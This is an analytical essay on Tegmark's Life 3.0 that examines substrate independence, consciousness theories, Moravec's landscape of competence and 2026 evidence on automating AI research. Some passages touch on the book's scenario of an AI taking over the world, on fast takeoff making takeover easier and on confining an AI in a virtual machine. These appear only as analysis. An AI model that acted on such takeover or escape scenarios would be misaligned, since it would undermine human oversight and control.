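Neither problem weakens Tegmark's claim about intelligence much. A rock can't play chess however an observer labels its states, and the observer would have to work out good moves before reading them off the rock. Putnam accepted that a rock can't match a machine whose inputs and outputs are specific physical things, such as signals from eyes and movements of hands. But he objected that if only these inputs and outputs distinguish us from rocks, the computational view reduces to behaviourism, which equates having a mind with being disposed to behave in certain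 ways. This is a serious objection to a theory of the mind, but it matters less for Tegmark's definition of intelligence, which is already about what a system accomplishes.

### Energy and the material

Turing's proof leaves out energy, and the philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that this undermines substrate independence. His reason is that different materials need different amounts of energy to process information, so information processing depends on the material. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, which limited how large brains could become during evolution. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, about the output of a nuclear power plant. The brain uses around 20 watts, so the computers would need about 25 million times as much power.

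These figures show that the material affects how much energy a computation needs. Tegmark can accept this, because a computation that uses 25 million times as much energy is still the same computation. Thagard concludes only that we can't assume human thinking will transfer to computers, not that AI is impossible. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) draws on Thagard to argue that life depends on a continuous flow of energy but not on carbon. Tegmark could say much the same of computation, which needs a power supply as well as a substrate.

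Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, argues that the brain is not "practically medium independent". A system is practically medium independent, in her sense, if some formal description accounts for everything we have observed it doing and could feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material. Existing neural-network models of brain areas run on chips, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and reproduce only a few of its abilities. A model that included every relevant molecule might reproduce them all, but it would take far too much computing power to run.

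Her explanation is that one can't both exploit a material fully and remain free to switch to another. If someone signals with an arm, a code with two positions, up and down, conveys one bit and would work equally well with a flag. A code that uses the arm's exact angle conveys more, but it depends on how arms move. Computers also use energy to keep their other physical properties from interfering, for example by running fans. Natural selection would have worked against such waste, so brains probably exploit whatever their cells happen to do.

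Seth gives the example of Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the circuits worked only in a particular position relative to the power supply, or at a particular room temperature. This supports Chirimuuta's point about evolution, but it also suggests a gap in her argument. One of Thompson's circuits had to tell two tones apart, which ordinary circuits can also do. Even if evolution's way of doing something depends on one material, there may be other ways of doing it.

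Chirimuuta largely grants this. She concludes that human-like AGI, which she takes to include consciousness and understanding, isn't feasible on digital hardware, but she allows that artificial networks may have an "alien" form of intelligence. Tegmark's definition of intelligence doesn't require a machine to think like a person, so an alien intelligence could satisfy it.

The AI of 2026 is good evidence that strong performance doesn't require biology. GPT-6.2 Astra, a program running on digital chips, got a perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, albeit with a special test setup. Such systems do use a lot of power. Chirimuuta quotes a comparison between the brain's 17 watts and a large computing cluster's 2 megawatts, which is about 118,000 times as much. But at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 2 megawatts costs about $1.75 million a year, which many companies can afford, and one cluster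 can serve many users. Energy costs limit how much machine intelligence people can run, but they haven't prevented it.

### What a game character could know

Tegmark claims that a conscious game character couldn't tell what hardware she runs on. This is right if the program is completely sealed off from the outside world. Her thoughts are steps in the program, and the program goes through the same steps on every machine, so she would reach the same conclusions about her hardware whatever it was. She wouldn't notice if the machine were slower, because her thoughts and the clocks in her world would slow down together.

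Most real programs can read the computer's clock, receive messages and be affected by memory errors, all of which may reveal something about the hardware. Chirimuuta quotes a remark by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, that a computer's speed lets us rule out certain slow components. A character who could compare her speed with an outside clock could make the same inference.

The book's opening story illustrates the difference. Tegmark (2017) describes developers who confine software written by their AI to a virtual machine, a program that simulates a computer. The software receives one audio file and returns one text document, and the rules of the simulated machine are like laws of physics to it. The developers decide against selling computer games partly because a game needs full access to the player's hardware and so can't be confined this way. A character in an ordinary game might therefore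 have a chance of finding out what she runs on.

A blog review of the book raises the question of whether physicists' search for a Theory of Everything is futile if a program can't know its substrate. The search isn't futile, because physicists could still find the laws behind everything they observe, much as the character could work out the rules of her game. But they couldn't rule out that something else lay underneath.

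### Wyatt's charge of Platonism

In a review of the book, John Wyatt (2020) calls Tegmark's outlook "a modern physicist's version of ancient Platonism". He objects that Tegmark treats bodies and hardware as limited and disposable, and information as what matters.

Tegmark's point that every pattern needs some substrate answers part of this. Unlike Plato's forms, which exist whether or not anything material embodies them, a wave can't exist without a medium. But Wyatt mainly objects to a ranking of what is valuable, and someone can agree that software needs hardware and still treat the hardware as disposable. Tegmark encourages this reading when he ends the Edge essay with "Matter doesn't matter." His more careful claim is that we *often* care only about the pattern. This is true of surfers and programmers, but it doesn't settle whether people should feel that way about their own bodies.

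Tegmark is much closer to Plato in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), where he argues that the physical world is itself an abstract mathematical structure. A reader can reject this claim and still accept everything in chapter 2, including the argument about intelligence.

### From intelligence to consciousness

Tegmark calls consciousness substrate-independent "twice over", meaning that it is two levels above matter. Particles that move in the right patterns carry out computations, and computations that follow the right principles, which nobody yet knows, give rise to experience. He discusses this in chapter 8.

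The argument about intelligence doesn't show that consciousness is substrate independent too. That requires a further premise, that consciousness is the way information feels when a system processes it in certain ways. Tegmark's definition of intelligence doesn't help, because it concerns only what a system can do. A machine that keeps finding winning moves is good at chess whatever goes on inside it, but acting as if it were in pain doesn't settle whether it feels any.

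Seth rejects the premise and defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He allows that life might not require carbon. Much of his case is a response to a well-known argument for computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. In this argument, surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. It seems odd that consciousness should vanish at some point, or fade without the person mentioning it, so the silicon brain is presumably conscious too.

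Seth, following the philosopher Ned Block, objects that the thought experiment assumes what it is meant to prove. If consciousness depends on living cells, it would change as silicon replaced them. Seth also doubts that such exact replacements are possible. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, for instance, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons also fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. These difficulties weaken the thought experiment, which relies on the replacement being exact, though Seth acknowledges that they don't disprove computational functionalism.

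Seth also gives a reason to doubt that brains are like sound waves. Programmers can ignore transistors because engineers designed computers to keep small physical variations from affecting the software. Nobody designed the brain that way, and its fine chemical details may affect its large-scale activity. Researchers have begun to develop measures of how well one can predict a system's large-scale behaviour without its fine details, so the question is partly empirical.

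Integrated information theory, on which Tegmark draws, poses a different problem for him. According to the theory, a system's consciousness depends on Φ, the degree to which its parts form a causal whole. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) discusses two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs. One has a Φ above zero. The other has more parts, but its signals flow in only one direction, and its Φ is zero. In *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014), Tononi and Koch conclude that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even while faithfully simulating a human brain.

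The theory doesn't require biology, however. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical causal structure were similar enough to ours. On this theory, consciousness is substrate-independent only in the sense that silicon could replace carbon. Running the right program isn't enough, so Tegmark's game character would feel almost nothing on a conventional computer. To keep his claim that consciousness is substrate-independent "twice over", Tegmark has to reject this part of the theory or take "processed in certain ways" to refer only to software.

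A functionalist can also place requirements on the hardware. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) bases functionalism on structure that a system has regardless of how anyone interprets it, which is also a response to the problem of Putnam's rock. On this view, digital hardware is neither automatically disqualified nor automatically sufficient. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) suggests another compromise, in which biology guides the search for the kinds of information processing that matter. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) call substrate independence a debatable metaphysical hypothesis. That is fair about consciousness, but their alternative is no less metaphysical, since it treats experience as fundamental and life as its necessary physical sign.

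These disputes concern more than one claim. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* that someone can reject computational functionalism and still think a digital machine with the right hardware could be conscious, or accept functionalism but deny that digital machines could be conscious, for instance because they think the relevant computation has to be analogue.

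In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much such assumptions matter. They distinguish five levels for describing a system, from its behaviour to its relationship with its environment, and ask which level consciousness depends on. Tegmark's premise amounts to choosing the computational level. In the paper's illustrative assessments of current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how much weight each level gets and how one interprets the evidence. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

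## The landscape of human competence and the rising water

Tegmark's argument about computation shows at most that machines could match human intelligence. To describe which human skills they would match first, and how far they had got by 2017, he borrows a picture from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Moravec's flood

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) imagines a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. Computer performance is water that slowly floods the land. It began to cover the lowlands around 1950, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Moravec expected the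 peaks to be underwater within half a century, or by about 2048.

The order of the heights in the landscape reflects Moravec's paradox. Perception and movement feel easy to us but are hard for computers, while arithmetic is hard for us and easy for them. Moravec's evolutionary explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so we are still bad at it. Tegmark adds that more than a quarter of the brain is devoted to sensory and motor tasks. This is why recognizing a friend in a photo feels easier than multiplying 314,159 by 271,828.

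In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) explains why people find arithmetic so hard. A clerk adding up a column has to ignore the noise down the hall, the feel of the chair and any family worries, and one missed digit can make the total wrong. Most of the effort goes into suppressing the rest of the mind. A few cogwheels in Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator could add better because they did nothing else.

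Moravec thought hardware determined how fast the water would rise. To estimate how much computing a brain does, he started with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second to do the same job. That is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. He expected home computers to reach this before 2030.

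Moravec checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue's specialized chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec gave no independent reason for that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

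Moravec's history of AI is better evidence. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) reports that the machines AI researchers could afford went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. So although computers improved enormously, a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. Then the available power began doubling every year, and machines were soon reading text, recognizing speech and driving across the country. The timing fits his view, although one episode isn't enough to separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better methods.

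### What Tegmark changed

Tegmark quotes the passage and draws the landscape himself. In his caption, elevation represents how hard a task is for computers, and sea level represents what computers can do. He leaves out Moravec's sentence saying that we all live on the mountaintops and that only a few people work each patch of lower ground.

Together, these changes affect what height means. In Moravec's text, the high ground is where people are strong, because those skills were long important for survival, so the claim that computers will get there last is a prediction that could turn out to be false. In Tegmark's caption, height means difficulty for computers, which makes the claim true by definition.

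### What raises the water

Tegmark says the water rises partly because computation keeps getting cheaper as engineers move the same software to better hardware. He says the pace is steady because each generation of technology helps people build the next.

One can check Tegmark's rule that costs halve every couple of years against his other figures. For example, costs must halve about 60 times to fall by a factor of 10^18, since log₂(10^18) ≈ 60.

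| | Factor | Halvings or doublings | Time at two years each | Period Tegmark gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the cost of computation | 10^18 | 60 | 120 years | Over a century |
| Fall in the cost of hard drives | 10^8 | 27 | 53 years | About 60 years |
| Fall in the cost of working memory | 10^13 | 43 | 86 years | About 60 years |
| Room left for computing power to grow | 10^33 | 110 | 219 years | Over two centuries |

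The figures fit his rule, except that the price of working memory fell faster, halving about every 17 months. The last row comes from Tegmark's MIT colleague Seth Lloyd, who calculated how much computing the laws of physics allow a clump of matter to do.

Lloyd's limit shows that physics won't stop the trend soon, but engineers may still not find a way to continue it. Impett complains that Tegmark dismisses the practical difficulty of building a superintelligence and treats physical law as the only limit. Cheaper hardware also doesn't necessarily bring greater ability, because a computer that runs the same program a thousand times faster usually just gives the same answers sooner. Chess is unusual because a faster machine can look further ahead, but even there Moravec credits a handful of good ideas as well as speed.

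### The tipping point

So far, people have improved the machines. Tegmark argues that this could change at a critical sea level, where machines become able to design AI. Machines could then improve machines, "potentially much faster than humans could have done", and the water could quickly flood all the remaining land.

Tegmark compares the level at which machines can design AI to the threshold for a universal computer. A system above it would have "universal intelligence", meaning that with enough time and resources it could make itself as good as any other intelligent entity at any goal, for example by acquiring better social skills. Turing proved his result about universal computers, but Tegmark supports his own claim only with an analogy. A machine that designs AI as well as today's researchers could build the same systems they can, but it might also get stuck on the same problems.

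Whether progress speeds up also depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose that each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last, and that the first takes a year to design its successor. If each successor takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the generations take 1, 0.75, 0.56 years and so on, which adds up to less than four years no matter how many generations there are. If each takes three times as much work, they take 1, 1.5, 2.25 years and so on, so progress slows down even though machines do all the research.

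In Chapter 4, Tegmark treats the tipping point as the start of a possible intelligence explosion. He argues that a fast takeoff makes it easier for someone to take over the world, while a slow one makes many competing players more likely. In his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson treats the passage about the tipping point as Tegmark's explanation for the book's opening story, in which one team's AI takes over the world while no other team is remotely close. The passage may explain the speed of the takeover, but it doesn't explain why the other teams are so far behind.

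Chapter 3 applies the landscape metaphor to jobs. Tegmark thinks workers are mostly crowding onto the land that is still dry, the existing jobs that machines can't yet do, rather than moving into new professions. When he ranks today's occupations by number of jobs, the first new one is software developer, in twenty-first place. In a 2018 TED talk, he advises people to avoid "careers at the waterfront". The book suggests looking for work that needs social intelligence, creativity or an unpredictable environment, and its list of safer professions includes nurse, hairdresser, scientist and programmer.

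Chapter 6 uses Lloyd's limit. Tegmark argues that the distant future is in some ways easier to analyze than the near future, because the laws of physics, rather than our current understanding, set its limits. This argument is more persuasive about what life could eventually do than about what it will do.

### Where the water is in late 2026

Theorem proving was much harder for machines to master than its place in the foothills of Moravec's landscape suggests. In 1996, the program EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. In a passage quoted by SuperSummary, Tegmark counted theorem proving among the things machines were "good or excellent" at in 2017. Yet AI only began to solve famous open problems in large numbers in 2026. That September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem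 by publishing a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is a century of work for a single agent. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

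Robots can now do some of the physical tasks on Moravec's peaks. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That was a proof of concept on one kind of task, with recurring parts. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A healthy adult would presumably do better, so Moravec was broadly right that machines would match humans at research mathematics before everyday movement.

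Moravec was wrong about how AI would develop. In 2000 he expected the robot industry to lead, with machines developing from lizard-like to monkey-like to humanlike minds and taking up abstract reasoning last. He doubted that reasoning programs would ever acquire "comprehensive verbal common sense". Today's language models learned much of their common sense from text, without a robot body. But they are quite unlike the hand-written reasoning programs he had in mind, and he was right that learning from examples would matter more and more.

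For Tegmark, the most important question is whether the water has reached AI design. OpenAI gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that they completed 46% of these without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The evaluator METR measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for public models on mostly software tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

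The research group Epoch AI got a more sobering result when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that no model met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, both serious weaknesses in a researcher.

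AI design is evidently passing to machines gradually. Thompson (2023), in *AI: The Great Flood*, wrote that AI was already "designing itself in both hardware and software", which was true in a loose sense. Machines and people now improve AI together, and the machines' share is growing, so there may never be a particular day when the water crosses Tegmark's critical level. *What will be left for us to work on?*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That seems right about jobs, which also depend on how quickly employers adopt the technology, but it doesn't rule out a rapid speed-up in AI research itself.

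### Measuring the height

If height just means difficulty for computers, no result could prove the landscape metaphor wrong, because a task counts as low ground once AI can do it and as high ground until then. Using the metaphor to predict AI's progress requires knowing the heights in advance.

Moravec's measure, how long a skill mattered for our ancestors' survival, has a mixed record. Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, points out that vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Then deep learning made computers much better at recognizing objects around 2012. Computers therefore became good at an ancient skill well before they became good at research mathematics, a very recent one. Narayanan adds that the main ideas of deep learning already existed in the 1980s, but the breakthrough came only once researchers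 began to use graphics chips. The early progress in vision counts against the paradox, but the need for graphics chips supports Moravec's other claim, that inadequate hardware was holding AI back.

Narayanan mainly objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind, so the tasks they do discuss seem to show that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but it matters less for Moravec's few examples, since walking was harder to automate than arithmetic.

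Narayanan also offers a more useful guide to difficulty, suggesting that AI may get very good where it can quickly check its answers, as in chess, and struggle where it can't, as in legal argument. He wrote that reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved". AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit his suggestion, because a computer can check a formal proof, though they may seem to contradict his claim about open-ended reasoning.

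Height could also represent the time a task takes people. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of work task. People with experience of the job judged whether a manager would accept the output without edits. If AI progress came in "crashing waves", models would succeed at nearly all short tasks and fail at nearly all long ones, and each improvement would suddenly make a new range of tasks feasible. If it came as a "rising tide", success would fall only gently as tasks got longer, and each improvement would raise success on tasks of all lengths at once.

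They found a rising tide. Across all models, 60% of outputs were acceptable, and making a task ten times as long lowered that share by only about 6.6 percentage points. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' share of acceptable outputs rose from about 60% to over 70% on tasks that take people an hour and a half, with similar gains on shorter and longer tasks.

Despite the name, this fits Moravec's picture poorly. A flood divides the land into wet and dry, whereas these models failed at many short tasks and succeeded at many long ones. In about half of the job families (groups of related occupations), task length had no detectable effect on success, so the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of its height there. The study also covers only work that involves text. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, at 69%, but the tasks did not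 include physical repairs.

### Whether the water has one level

Tegmark says it makes no sense to measure intelligence with a single number such as an IQ, yet the sea level in his picture is a single number. The picture therefore seems to contradict his account of intelligence.

One can test how well a single number works. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

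score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is close to a measured water level and a measured height. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 12%.

The heights here still come from the models' own scores, but the formula could have failed. If one model were much better at coding and another much better at everything else, no single C for each would fit. The formula fit fairly well, explaining about 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues say that one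 number can't fully capture what a model can do.

Other researchers have used a method from intelligence testing to measure how much of the variation in scores a single common factor can explain. In people, it typically explains 40–60%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for frontier models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the figure peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. AI abilities may therefore be becoming less correlated, but the 64% figure is based on just four models. Krakauer also warns that comparing early models, which were bad at everything, with later ones that are good at everything can inflate such figures.

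These results partly support Tegmark. A single number can roughly rank language models because companies build them in similar ways from similar data. That doesn't mean the same number can compare a language model with a person or a chess computer. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, rates AI on nine separate scales in its AI Capability Indicators, including language, social interaction and manipulating objects.

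A high average can also hide uneven performance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence beside "holes" of error, and cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, observes that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but that this isn't true of AI.

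The picture allows for some of this, since a landscape can have a deep pit next to a cliff. It fits less well when a model answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another that means the same to us, because the same task is then both wet and dry. Difficulty can also depend on the setting. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that work inside an organization is hard partly because of how people divide, coordinate and supervise it, which few benchmarks test. This may be one reason models that do so well on benchmarks fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

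The best defence of the picture is that it claims only a general trend. Moravec and Tegmark mainly wanted to persuade people that computers would keep taking over skills that seemed safely human, including the ones we are best at. They have been right so far, and uneven progress across skills doesn't count against that claim. But Tegmark also uses the picture to advise people on careers and to argue for a tipping point, and both uses require more than a trend. Career advice requires knowing which skills AI will take over next, and programming, which he listed as fairly safe, is now among the skills where AI is improving fastest. The tipping point requires AI design to be easier for machines than the hardest human skills, and machines that can design AI to be able to master the remaining skills.
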